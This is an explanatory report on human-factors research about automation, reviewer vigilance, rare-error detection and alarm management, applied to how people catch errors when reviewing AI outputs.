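Each stage also has levels. At the stage of choosing an action, the software could list several antibiotics, recommend one, or order one unless the doctor vetoes it. Researchers say a system has a higher degree of automation if it covers later stages or works at higher levels. This gives a ranking but no exact scale, and it can't settle every comparison. It is unclear, for example, whether software that makes a firm diagnosis and stops there is more automated than software that tentatively lists diagnoses and treatments.

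The psychologist Christopher Wickens summed up the expected effect in a talk for the National Academies: "The higher the tree, the harder it falls." According to this "lumberjack effect", a higher degree of automation improves performance and reduces workload while the automation works, but worsens performance when it fails.

### The evidence for the lumberjack effect

Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey tested this in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. For each experiment, they ranked the systems by degree of automation, ranked the results (counting only statistically significant differences), and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of +1 means the rankings match, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other.

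| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as rated by participants | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

All four averages are in the predicted direction, but the evidence is much stronger for the benefits in routine work than for the harms. Of the nine experiments on breakdowns, five found that more automation made performance worse, three found no clear relation, and one found that it improved performance. For awareness, five experiments found a loss, four found no effect, and two found a gain. The average for awareness was barely statistically significant in a one-sided test, which only looked for a loss, and would not have reached the usual threshold in a two-sided test.

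Another weakness of the awareness result is that Onnasch and colleagues had few direct measures of awareness, so they also counted errors of omission and commission as signs of lost awareness. But people can follow wrong advice for other reasons, and at least one student in the space-capsule experiments did so while knowing all the evidence against it. Counting errors as lost awareness also means that the finding that awareness falls partly repeats the finding that performance falls.

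Onnasch and colleagues thought the harm was greatest when automation moved from analyzing information to choosing an action. In the experiments that compared these two kinds of system, the correlation between the degree of automation and performance after a breakdown was −0.90. They suggest that people stay aware of a situation by choosing the action themselves, much as they remember words they have produced better than words they have read. This is plausible, and it matters for AI review, where the machine has usually made the choice already. But the −0.90 appears to rest on just two experiments, both by Manzey's group in Berlin, including the space-capsule study.

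Wrong advice can also be worse than none, as it was for the pilots in the aircraft-icing experiment. Suppose reviewers decide correctly 90% of the time without advice, 95% with correct advice and 70% with wrong advice (all invented figures). If they ignored the wrong advice, they would still be right about 90% of the time, so the drop to 70% means the advice caused some of them to make mistakes they would otherwise have avoided.

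Such an aid would still improve decisions overall as long as it was wrong less than 20% of the time. But the reviewers would catch fewer of its errors than their unaided accuracy suggests.

One experiment in the meta-analysis, Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), fits the lumberjack effect poorly. Thirty students eliminated colored boxes that moved across a screen, with ten different divisions of labor between person and computer. They did best when the computer carried out their decisions, but they recovered less well from failures if it had done all of that work. When the computer chose between options, their awareness was higher and their workload lower. They may have used the attention they saved to watch the rest of the screen.

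### Nuclear crews in a realistic simulator

Fourteen of the 18 experiments tested students. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), acknowledge that the meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex settings. Nuclear operators have years of training, work in crews, and have many instruments to consult, so the effect might not apply to them.

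Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested whether more automation leaves operators less aware, using licensed nuclear crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the workings of an entire plant. Eight crews of three worked through four scenarios with a computerized procedure system that did varying amounts of the work for them. In each scenario, the crew spent about half an hour testing the plant's pressure relief valves, and one valve stuck open. The crew was supposed to close a second valve behind it. Later disturbances made the stuck valve a problem again, and the crew had to deal with it before the reactor lost coolant.

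The crews' awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. Neither their workload nor their handling of the failure changed systematically.

Jamieson and Skraaning had reached similar conclusions from other experiments at the Halden Reactor Project, an international research program in Norway. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), they describe a 2009 experiment in which automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, with operators helping when something failed. The researchers expected to find operators out of the loop, so they searched the performance data for signs of it and had experts examine 17 probable cases. They concluded that the expected decline in performance had not occurred.

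An experiment in a French simulator found that automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on awareness, workload or the handling of failures. This is weaker evidence because the participants were mostly engineers rather than licensed operators, worked alone, and did not have to use the automated procedures.

Degree of automation can also be hard to measure in realistic settings. In a study of six realistic scenarios, Jamieson and Skraaning tried to calculate how automated each one was from the plant's records, for example by counting automatic actions or adding up their durations. Depending on the formula, they could justify almost any ranking. Degree of automation is easy to define for an aid that an experimenter has designed, but a control room has hundreds of automatic devices that switch on and off with the state of the plant. In *Levels of automation in human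 factors models for automation design* (2018), they question why design guidance still depends on a model that predicts so little.

### Was it a fair test?

Wickens and colleagues raised five objections to the nuclear experiment. One is that the lumberjack effect concerns aids that break down or give bad advice, but in this experiment a valve broke and the aid did not. A more capable aid that keeps working might well help a crew manage a broken valve. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that the stuck valve also stopped the automation, because the plant no longer met the conditions for the next step of the procedure. Endsley agrees with most of the other objections but thinks many real automation failures are like the one in the experiment.

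A second objection concerns the measure of awareness. After each scenario, operators rated the importance of eight readings, and the researchers compared these ratings with experts' ratings. Wickens and colleagues point out that an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Endsley adds that by the end of a scenario, operators may have worked out what they did not understand when they needed to.

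Jamieson and Skraaning respond that nobody has adequately validated any awareness measure for process control, and that the meta-analysis relied on indirect measures too. This criticism of the meta-analysis is fair, but it doesn't make their own measure any better, so their finding that awareness rose is hard to rely on. The finding was also only borderline in the overall statistical test, although a test for a steady upward trend gave a clearer result.

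With more automation, the operators reported more out-of-the-loop problems and worse cooperation with the system, which supports the lumberjack effect. Wickens and colleagues think the researchers gave these reports too little weight. Jamieson and Skraaning suggest the operators may simply have disliked unfamiliar technology. Either view could be right, but when licensed operators say a system makes their job harder, a plant should probably investigate even if their performance hasn't yet suffered.

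Wickens and colleagues also doubted that eight crews per condition were enough to detect an effect on performance, a reasonable worry because a small experiment can easily miss a real difference. Jamieson and Skraaning replied in *The Harder They Fall* (2020), adding data from two more scenarios in the same series. They calculated that the larger dataset had a 94% chance of detecting an effect, but they still found none on response time or task performance. That figure depends on the effect size they assumed, so they could have missed a small effect, though probably not a large one.

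Finally, the experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not test whether automation improves routine work but worsens the handling of failures. This gap matters more for the lumberjack effect as a whole than for oversight, where the main question is whether people can cope when something goes wrong.

Endsley later also objected that a relief valve stuck open in all four scenarios. After the first, crews may have expected another. Jamieson and Skraaning say that they randomized the order of the scenarios, and that many crews still failed to find or reuse the solution. Randomizing keeps practice from favoring one degree of automation, but some crews could still have been watching for a stuck valve, which would have made any effect of automation harder to detect.

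Endsley also argues that greater awareness need not contradict the lumberjack effect, because automation frees attention that people may use to follow the situation until another task competes for it. This explanation matches the experiments in the previous section, where people monitored an automated routine well when they had nothing else to do. It fits the meta-analysis less well, because Onnasch and colleagues found no sign that the number of tasks made a difference. Jamieson and Skraaning also reject the idea that their crews had only one task, since the crews had to watch for new problems while solving earlier ones.

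For evidence from outside the laboratory, Endsley points to 26 aircraft accidents and incidents involving automation and classifies 58% of them as cases where pilots were out of the loop or lacked awareness. These cases show that experienced professionals can lose awareness with serious results, but not how often this happens or whether it becomes more common as automation increases, because the list leaves out flights on which nothing went wrong.

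The nuclear experiment is decent evidence that a trained crew can use a procedure aid without handling a plant fault any worse. But the aid never gave wrong advice, so the experiment provides little evidence about how the same crew would respond to it, which is the more important case for someone who reviews AI recommendations.

### What counts as an automation failure?

In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson argue that researchers define automation failure either too narrowly or too broadly. Under a narrow definition, automation fails only when the system itself breaks down, for example from a power loss or programming error. Under a broad one, it fails whenever it does something the operator did not expect, so an autopilot that surprises a student pilot who misunderstands it counts as having failed.

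Skraaning and Jamieson propose a category of "systemic" failures, which arise from how automation interacts with the equipment around it. A sensor may feed the automation false readings, two automatic systems may work against each other, or a system may hide a fault by compensating for it, as the 747's autopilot did. *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) gives the example of the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, in which the automation behaved as designed but acted on unreliable input.

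An AI model can fail in this way too. If a page is missing from a patient's file, even a perfect summary of the remaining pages may be misleading, and a reviewer who has only the summary can't tell that anything is missing.

Some researchers want a wider definition of automation failure. Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, places failures within a system of people and machines. Skraaning and Jamieson agree that the wider system matters but worry that a concept covering every bad outcome would be impossible to test.

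Experiments have so far covered few kinds of failure. When Kanaan and Donmez sorted the failures used in driving research into Skraaning and Jamieson's categories, they found only two studies with systemic failures. In 2024 Skraaning described plans to study such failures with individual operators in a nuclear simulator. It is still unclear whether people handle a machine that works properly on bad information any better than one that is broken.

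### Combining highlighting with higher automation

In most of these experiments, each person used one degree of automation at a time. An AI system can provide several at once, for instance by highlighting evidence and recommending an action. Bowden and colleagues (2025) tested such a combination with 192 people in a simulated air traffic control task. The simpler automation highlighted aircraft on course to come too close to each other, and participants resolved these conflicts themselves. The more advanced automation resolved the conflicts for them. Each participant experienced one automation failure.

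| Automation provided | What failed | Share who missed the failure, compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|
| Resolving only | Resolving | (baseline) |
| Highlighting and resolving | Resolving only | 8 percentage points lower |
| Highlighting and resolving | Both | 15 percentage points higher |
| Highlighting only | Highlighting | 42 percentage points higher |

When the highlighting kept working, it helped participants notice the failure of the more advanced automation 23.6 seconds sooner than participants without highlighting. When both failed, participants did worse than if they had never had highlighting, apparently because they had come to rely on it to show them where to look.

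The last row does not fit the lumberjack effect, which predicts that people cope better when simpler automation fails. People with only the simpler automation missed its failure far more often than people with only the more advanced automation missed theirs. Software that highlights evidence leaves the decision to a person but also directs their attention, so they can easily overlook a conflict it fails to highlight. Keeping people involved in the decision may therefore not protect them if the software has already determined what they will look at.

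Many reviewers of AI output have even less information. Someone who receives only "reject this application" starts at the third stage of the work, after the software has gathered the information, interpreted it and chosen an action. Jamieson and Skraaning may be right about nuclear crews, but their operators could consult readings from a simulated plant at any time. A loan officer who sees only a recommendation must find the applicant's records to reach even the first level of awareness.

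Showing the reviewer evidence beside the recommendation should help if the evidence is still sound when the recommendation is wrong. When one AI model produces both, the evidence may be flawed too. If the model overlooks a bank statement, the statement will be missing from both its list of key evidence and the reasoning behind its recommendation. This resembles the condition in which both kinds of automation failed together and highlighting did more harm than good. The reviewer therefore also needs the original file, and enough time to look in it for things the model did not select.

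## How do rare errors and long hours of checking affect what reviewers catch?

A reviewer with the original file and enough time to read it can still miss an error because it comes late in a long shift or because the last few hundred files were fine. Reviewers can catch a smaller share of errors as they spend more hours checking, as errors become rarer, and as the machine becomes more reliable. These effects have different causes, and the evidence for some is much better than for others. People often treat them as one because anyone who reviews a good AI system's output for a living faces all three at once.

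### Hours on the task

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying why British radar operators were missing German submarines. He built a laboratory version of the job, in which people watched a clock hand move in regular steps and reported the occasional double jump. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) recount in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* that accuracy dropped steeply in the first half hour of a two-hour watch and more slowly after that. Psychologists call this drop the vigilance decrement.

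People can catch less for two reasons, which signal detection theory separates. They may become worse at telling faulty items from sound ones (a loss of sensitivity), or they may demand more evidence before reporting anything (a stricter threshold). With c as the catch rate and f as the wrongful override rate:

sensitivity = z(c) − z(f)

threshold = −½ [z(c) + z(f)]

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A reviewer with a stricter threshold for calling an output wrong catches fewer errors but also spoils fewer correct outputs. When a reviewer loses sensitivity, at least one of these rates gets worse without a matching improvement in the other.

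See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions in 1995 and found an average loss of sensitivity of 0.71 on a standardized scale, which is fairly large. But *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) describes a long dispute over how much of the effect is lost sensitivity. An earlier review by Swets concluded that a stricter threshold for reporting explains at least part of the drop in almost every study, and often all of it. Where sensitivity did fall significantly, it fell by about 20%. Daydreaming also complicates the measurement, because someone who reports nothing for a few minutes can look as if they have both lost sensitivity and adopted a stricter threshold.

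The decrement doesn't always appear. The psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded that detections do not decline when the signal stays in view. Unlike a double jump, a wrong figure in a report stays in view, so a reader whose attention lapses can still catch it later. Hemmerich and colleagues add that people do better when they control the pace. In response to Hancock's more radical objection that the decrement is largely a product of dull laboratory tasks, they point out that drivers of automated cars and people doing military surveillance show similar declines.

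The best evidence from real work comes from breast screening. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) found 608 studies of the vigilance decrement in a medical database, only four of them in real working conditions. They analyzed the mammograms of more than a million women in England, read by 360 experts. The share of cancers the experts found did not fall, even over as many as 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more. Their average time per case fell from 74 seconds to 55, and the share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, mainly because they raised fewer false alarms.

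Norwegian data are less reassuring. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, analyzed 2.9 million readings and estimated that radiologists caught 88.6% of cancers at the tenth case in a batch, 85.9% at the 150th and 82.4% at the 300th. These figures exclude cancers that both of a woman's radiologists missed. Radiologists could also reorder cases, and they seem to have moved suspicious ones to the front. Backmann and colleagues therefore dropped the first three cases in each batch, but some reordering may have remained. The English study handles this problem better because, in part of its data, two experts read the same batch in opposite orders.

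In both countries, readers became faster and less inclined to flag anything as they went on. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues interpret this as a stricter threshold with no loss of sensitivity. They suggest that English readers started out recalling so many women that they missed few additional cancers when they became stricter, while Norwegian readers had less room to become stricter without missing cancers.

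Checking AI-written reports is more like reading mammograms than monitoring radar, because the report stays on the screen until the reviewer has finished. Watching an AI agent work live, with each step scrolling past, is closer to monitoring radar. A reviewer's control over the pace also depends on the employer. In a study of 22 airport baggage screeners cited by Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, performance declined over time when bags came quickly, but showed little sign of decline when they came at a low or medium rate.

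### Rare errors

Rare errors are harder to catch, even when they stay in view and the reviewer isn't tired. In an artificial baggage-screening task that Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner ran in 2005, people missed 7% of targets when 50% of bags contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that it also affects trained radiologists and airport security officers, whose targets are very rare. Breast screening in North America involves three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

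The usual explanation is that when targets are rare, searchers need more evidence to call something a target and give up sooner when they haven't found one. Eye-tracking supports the second part. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that searchers look at fewer objects per bag as targets become rarer. In radiology, *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* reports that for more than a third of missed cancers, the radiologist never looked at the area around the cancer.

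*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's threshold for reporting one was stricter by about 1.8 standard deviations, a very large shift, while their sensitivity did not reliably change. Professionals shifted about as much as novices. The true effect is probably smaller, because the biggest shifts came from small studies, which can be a sign that journals published mainly the striking results. Caruso and colleagues could also use fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their criteria.

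A stricter threshold is not necessarily a mistake. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and that a reviewer's sensitivity is 3, which roughly fits a person who misses 7% of errors and wrongly flags 7% of correct outputs. Keeping sensitivity at 3 and changing only the threshold gives:

| Threshold | Share of errors missed | Errors missed | Correct outputs flagged | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
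| Neutral | 7% | 0.7 | 66 | 67 |
| Strict | 30% | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Very strict | 51% | 5 | 1 | 6 |

This reviewer would make the fewest mistakes with a threshold that misses half of the errors. If missing an error is 100 times as bad as flagging a correct output, the neutral threshold is the best of the three. So the low-prevalence effect is a problem mainly where misses are much worse than false alarms, as in screening for cancers or bombs. For a reviewer of AI-written marketing copy, flagging less when errors are rare may be close to the right policy.

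Feedback makes the effect larger. When people learned after every item whether they had been right, their threshold shifted by nearly one standard deviation more than it did without feedback. Caruso and colleagues suggest that people learn to expect nothing after repeated confirmation that "nothing there" was the right answer. In some classification tasks without feedback, people do the reverse and widen the category to include milder and milder cases. Most reviewers of AI output don't find out immediately whether they were right, so laboratory figures may exaggerate the effect on them.

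Reviewers can still miss many rare cases when they get no feedback. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or not. In the main part, the students received no feedback but knew what proportion of the cells were cancerous. When that proportion was 10%, they missed an average of 51.1% of the cancerous cells.

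Epping and colleagues found that the miss rate rose when they used the majority verdict of seven students instead of individual verdicts. If each person independently catches an error with probability p, a majority of three catches it with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), which is lower than p whenever p is below one half. An organization that has three people vote on each AI output could therefore catch fewer rare errors than it would with one reviewer. Acting on any single reviewer's objection avoids this problem but produces more false alarms. In Norwegian breast screening, for example, a mammogram goes to a discussion if either radiologist finds it suspicious.

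Nearly all of this research involves looking at images. Checking a legal summary or code takes more reasoning and less visual searching, so the effect could be quite different in size. Still, reviewers of any material can stop reading early or demand more evidence before flagging an error.

### Reliable machines

Because a more reliable machine makes fewer errors, part of what looks like trust in it may be the low-prevalence effect. The clearest test of a rare failure is an experiment by Molloy and Parasuraman, *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996). They used a three-task flight simulation like the one Parasuraman and colleagues used in 1993, but the automated engine monitoring failed only once in a 30-minute session. About half of the participants who had all three tasks noticed the failure, and more of them noticed it when it came in the first ten minutes than in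 the last ten.

A group that did a simple vigilance task also got worse with time. But participants who had only the engine monitoring to do were as good at the end as at the beginning. So half an hour did not harm people who had one reasonably complex job, while it did harm people whose job was either very simple or split three ways. (Why competing tasks draw attention away from automation is a separate question, covered earlier.)

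The rarity of errors can't be the whole explanation for complacency, because people in the 1993 experiment also monitored poorly when the automation was constantly unreliable. May and colleagues tested different levels of reliability in the same year and found none at which complacency disappeared. Making an AI system slightly less reliable to keep its reviewers alert would therefore be a bad idea.

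Some researchers have proposed a first-failure effect, in which people handle the first failure after a long trouble-free period especially badly and later ones better. The evidence is mixed. Students in the space-capsule experiment who met a wrong diagnosis early checked more for the rest of the session. But participants in the 1993 experiment kept missing failures even though there were many, and some of Skitka's students followed every wrong instruction. One possible reason is that people learn nothing from a failure they don't notice. If so, reviewers would improve only after the first failure they catch, which may come long after the first one that occurs.

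Rieger, Onnasch, Roesler and Manzey argue in *Why Highly Reliable Decision Support Systems Often Lead to Suboptimal Performance* (2025) that reviewers of reliable machines often intervene too much, whereas the concern so far has been that they do too little. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* explains the argument for general readers. When an AI system is more accurate than a person, the two together often do better than the person but worse than the AI alone, because the person overrides correct advice. The article reports this pattern in medical diagnosis, baggage screening, face matching and the detection of fake reviews.

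In-Mind offers several reasons. People underestimate the system even when they have seen its accuracy figures, and they find human advice easier to accept. The article gives most weight to the wish to be useful. A person who is responsible for a decision feels uncomfortable just approving it. This explanation seems plausible but is harder to demonstrate than the underestimation.

An experiment on detecting financial fraud supports the same conclusion. Starke and Baber, in *The effect of known decision support reliability on outcome quality*, told one group that a system was 100% reliable, a second that it was 90% reliable and a third that it was 80% reliable. They told a fourth group nothing about its reliability. Only the people who believed it was 100% reliable followed it systematically. The experiment had only 36 participants, so the differences between groups are uncertain.

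The table of thresholds shows how people can both miss a machine's errors and overrule its correct answers. A reviewer with the strict threshold misses 30% of errors, which is alarming if the errors are cancers. Yet the same reviewer flags too many correct outputs to get the best overall accuracy, which would require missing 51% of errors. The same behavior can therefore seem too lax in research on missed targets and too interfering in research on human-AI teams. If a reviewer has low sensitivity, no threshold will produce both few misses and few wrongful overrides.

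### One reviewer's shift

A reviewer who checks 300 AI outputs in an eight-hour shift without breaks has an average of 96 seconds for each. The English mammogram readers took less time, but they were highly trained and answered one question about a set of images, whereas 96 seconds is very little time to check a ten-page contract.

If one output in 1,000 is wrong, the reviewer sees an error every three or four shifts on average. About three-quarters of shifts and a fifth of five-day weeks contain no errors. A reviewer who catches half of the errors finds one about every seven shifts.

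Now suppose the reviewer catches 80% of errors and wrongly changes 1% of correct outputs, which would be respectable with a less reliable system. In an average shift, this person fixes 0.24 errors and creates three, so only about 7% of the changes are improvements. If colleagues keep reporting that the AI was right, the reviewer has good reason to stop objecting, and the catch rate will probably fall.

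Even a reviewer who catches every error will reduce the number of mistakes here only if they introduce errors into fewer than about one in 1,000 correct outputs. Review can still be worthwhile above that rate if the AI's errors are much more harmful than the reviewer's.

### Better AI with less attentive reviewers

A falling catch rate is therefore a poor sign of whether things are getting worse. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, propose judging oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. With e as the AI's error rate, and leaving wrongful overrides aside, replacing an old system (1) with a new one (2) lets fewer errors per 1,000 outputs past the reviewer when:

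e₂(1 − c₂) < e₁(1 − c₁)

If e₂ alone is smaller than the right-hand side, the new system does better even if its reviewer catches no errors. The table gives invented cases.

| Situation | AI errors per 1,000 | Catch rate | Errors that get through per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old AI, attentive reviewer | 10 | 80% | 2 |
| Much better AI, less attentive reviewer | 1 | 40% | 0.6 |
| Much better AI, no reviewer | 1 | 0% | 1 |
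| Slightly better AI, less attentive reviewer | 7 | 60% | 2.8 |
| Much better AI after a faulty update, less attentive reviewer | 50 | 40% | 30 |

With the much better AI, the number of errors that get through falls by 70% even though the catch rate halves. With the slightly better AI, more errors get through because the reviewers' loss of attention outweighs the improvement in the AI.

Total harm can also rise while the error rate falls. When the rate drops from 2 errors per 1,000 to 0.6, total harm increases if the remaining errors are on average more than about 3.3 times as damaging. This could happen if developers fix the obvious mistakes first and leave subtle ones that nobody notices until they have done a lot of damage. The catch rate would then fall even if the reviewer hadn't changed, because the errors that were easy to catch would be gone. Harm can also rise if the organization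 responds to the better system by giving it more than about 3.3 times as many cases, or more dangerous ones.

Attentive reviewers would be most valuable after the faulty update. If they still caught 80% of errors, 10 errors per 1,000 outputs would get through instead of 30. Reviewers' attention might recover, because people report errors more readily when errors are common. At 300 outputs per shift, a 5% error rate means 15 errors on the first day, and even a reviewer who catches 40% would find about six, which should make most people suspicious. Greater attention would not help if the update produced only errors that the reviewer can't recognize.

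## What does alarm research say about flags and warnings shown to reviewers?

Reviewers can't examine every output closely all day, so an obvious remedy is software that marks the ones that most need checking. A second program might flag a doubtful figure in an AI-written report, or an AI agent might ask for approval before it deletes a file. Control rooms began using alarms for the same purpose decades ago, and their operators have long had to deal with alarms they couldn't keep up with or no longer believed.

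The International Society of Automation's technical report *Alarm Monitoring, Assessment, and Audit* (2022) defines an alarm as a signal of a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition "requiring a timely response". *Why is alarm management an issue?*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, adds that every alarm should have a defined response and leave operators enough time to carry it out. A message that only reports that a pump has started should therefore not be an alarm. Many AI flags would also fail this test. For example, a yellow highlight meaning "the model is less sure here" leaves the reviewer to guess what to do.

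Safety calculations assume that even a proper alarm reduces risk by only a limited amount. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* treats a basic safety alarm and the operator who answers it as together cutting risk by a factor of at most ten, which would mean that at least one dangerous event in ten gets past them.

### The explosion at Milford Haven

On July 24, 1994, an explosion and fires at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, injured 26 people. A thunderstorm had disturbed the plant that morning, and the operators spent hours trying to steady it. A valve that should have let liquid out of a vessel was shut, but the control system showed it as open. Liquid kept flowing in, overfilled the pipework leading to the flare, and escaped when a pipe broke.

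HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists several failings, including poor maintenance, a modification whose consequences nobody had assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. The control panel's graphics also gave no overview of the process, and the number of alarms made the operators less effective. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators had to deal with 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds.

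Most of those alarms may have been true. One fault in a plant can push dozens of measurements past their limits, and each may have its own alarm. In *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, Stanton, Harrison and colleagues criticize designing alarms one measurement at a time, and cite an estimate of 50 to 300 alarms a minute in a major nuclear incident. More time per alarm might not have been enough at Milford Haven, though, since the operators were also looking at an incorrect valve position.

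Alarm systems can also fail during normal operation. According to the industry group HPOG, explosions at an Australian gas plant in 1998 killed two people and cut off Melbourne's gas for two weeks. One incident at the plant had set off 8,500 alarms, but even on ordinary days there were 300 to 400, which operators routinely ignored. Some alarms never switch off, and others go on and off repeatedly because a measurement is hovering around its limit. Stanton and colleagues cite a study of a fertilizer plant in which operators acted on only 7% of alarms.

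### Where the benchmarks come from

The best-known guide to alarm systems is Publication 191 of the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA), now in its fourth edition as EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024). Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* gives the benchmarks from the 1999 edition:

| Situation | Alarms in ten minutes | EEMUA's judgment |
|---|---|---|
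| Normal running | Fewer than 1 | The goal |
| Normal running | 2 | Manageable |
| Normal running | 5 | Probably too demanding |
| Just after an upset | Fewer than 10 | Manageable |
| Just after an upset | More than 20 | Hard to cope with |

ISA-18.2, the International Society of Automation's standard, uses similar figures of one or two alarms per ten minutes in normal running and fewer than ten in any ten-minute period. IChemE, the Institution of Chemical Engineers, describes an alarm flood as a rate higher than the operator can manage, for example more than ten in ten minutes, and considers the flood over when the rate drops below five. Emerson, a control-system maker, says a typical target is to spend less than 1% of the time in flood.

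These numbers are less scientific than they look. In Automation World's *Consortium Reports New Findings on Alarm Rates* (2010), the human factors engineer David Strobhar says that EEMUA's targets were generally consensus estimates and that ISA-18.2 essentially reused them. His organization, the Center for Operator Performance, is a consortium of plant operators and equipment makers that paid for experiments to test the targets.

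In the first experiment, more than 30 students at Louisiana State University responded to alarms on a pipeline simulator. They did equally well at one, two, five and ten alarms per ten minutes, and slowed down only at 20. *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards* (2015) therefore recommends no more than one alarm a minute, which is several times the usual target for normal operation.

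The second experiment, Buddaraju's *Performance of control room operators in alarm management* (2011), tested 25 working pipeline and refinery operators at higher rates, from 15 to 30 alarms per ten minutes, for an hour at a time. Response times differed significantly between the rates of 25 and 30. Chemical Processing reports that operators took 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 at the highest, where a queue began to form. At 26 seconds each, the 30 alarms that arrived every ten minutes would take 13 minutes to handle, although the 26 seconds probably include some time waiting in the queue.

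So the benchmarks are probably cautious for a trained person whose only task is handling alarms, but they may not be for someone who also has a plant to run. Chemical Processing warns that alarm rates mean little without knowing the rest of the workload. The experiments measured how quickly and accurately people handled alarms over an hour or less, so they can't show whether people would start to ignore alarms over a year. The Australian plant's 300 to 400 alarms a day is only two or three per ten minutes, not far above the usual target.

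The numbers themselves don't apply to AI review. An operator could deal with a simulated alarm in about 20 seconds, but checking a flagged clause in a contract might take four minutes. Ten such flags arriving in ten minutes would take 40 minutes to check.

### Fewer alarms, or better ones?

Removing unimportant alarms slows the rate at which alarms arrive and raises the share of them that matter. Stanton and colleagues set out to separate these two effects with 45 volunteers, none of whom worked in a control room. The volunteers classified each message in a scrolling list as one of four kinds of target alarm or as a non-target, and did a puzzle about rotated shapes whenever they had time. Messages arrived every one, four or eight seconds, and 2%, 6% or 10% of them were targets.

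People were worse at telling targets from other messages when a message arrived every second than when one arrived every four or eight seconds. Their performance didn't differ between the two slower rates, and the share of messages that were targets had no effect. Stanton and colleagues concluded that the arrival rate matters but that the proportion of irrelevant alarms doesn't necessarily matter.

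This is weak evidence that false alarms are harmless. Each combination of conditions had only five people, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect. The volunteers also had to classify every message, so none of them could stop responding to the list, as the operators in Australia had. And the researchers measured sensitivity, whereas rare targets mainly affect people's threshold for reporting one.

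Stanton and colleagues review earlier experiments with alarm displays. Sanquist and Fujita (1989) tested one that color-coded alarms and removed 80% of them. Operators using it took more actions and needed longer to bring the situation under control. Baker and colleagues (1985) could not show that a similar system improved performance either. Stanton and colleagues suggest that supposedly redundant alarms help operators follow what is happening, so removing them forces operators to search for that information elsewhere.

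Chemical Processing's *How Good Are Techniques For Handling Abnormal Situations?* describes a newer test, also published in a journal as *Impact of alarm management and automation on abnormal operations* (2022). Eleven working operators from a Canadian ethylene plant handled a simulated compressor failure in which they had to find a valve that stayed open although the display showed it as closed. They got about 250 alarms with ordinary settings and about five when the alarms adjusted to the state of the plant.

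The operators reported much less workload with five alarms, but the plant burned off about the same amount of gas between the first alarm and the operator finding the faulty valve. Automating the routine steps reduced both the workload and the waste. Chemical Processing describes the changes together as a dramatic improvement, which is fair for the automation. The alarm change alone seems to have made the job much easier without much effect on how well operators did it, similar to the older results. That may still be useful, because a less exhausted operator may do better in the tenth hour of a shift, which the test didn't cover.

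### Acting on a warning and relaxing without one

In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer distinguishes compliance, which means acting on a warning, from reliance, which means relaxing when there is none. Reliance in this sense is narrower than over-reliance, which includes accepting any wrong output. A reviewer who opens the original file because of a flag is complying, and one who skims whatever isn't flagged is relying. Too much compliance leads to commission errors, and too much reliance leads to omission errors.

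In theory, compliance should depend on how many warnings are real, and reliance on how many silent cases are really fine. Let e be the AI's error rate, h the share of wrong outputs that a tool flags, and a the share of correct outputs that it flags by mistake. Then:

share of flags that are real = e·h / [e·h + (1 − e)·a]

share of unflagged outputs that are correct = (1 − e)(1 − a) / [(1 − e)(1 − a) + e(1 − h)]

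Suppose that 10 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and that a tool flags 90% of the wrong outputs and 10% of the correct ones. It flags nine wrong outputs and 99 correct ones, so only nine of its 108 flags mark real errors. Of the 892 outputs without a flag, one is wrong.

A tool can be useful even if 11 out of 12 of its flags are false. In the earlier example, a 30-second check finds 90% of errors and an undetected error wastes an hour. Checking a flagged output then saves 270 seconds on average, while checking an unflagged one saves less than four. A reviewer who checks only the flagged outputs does about a ninth of the work and leaves just one error among the unchecked outputs.

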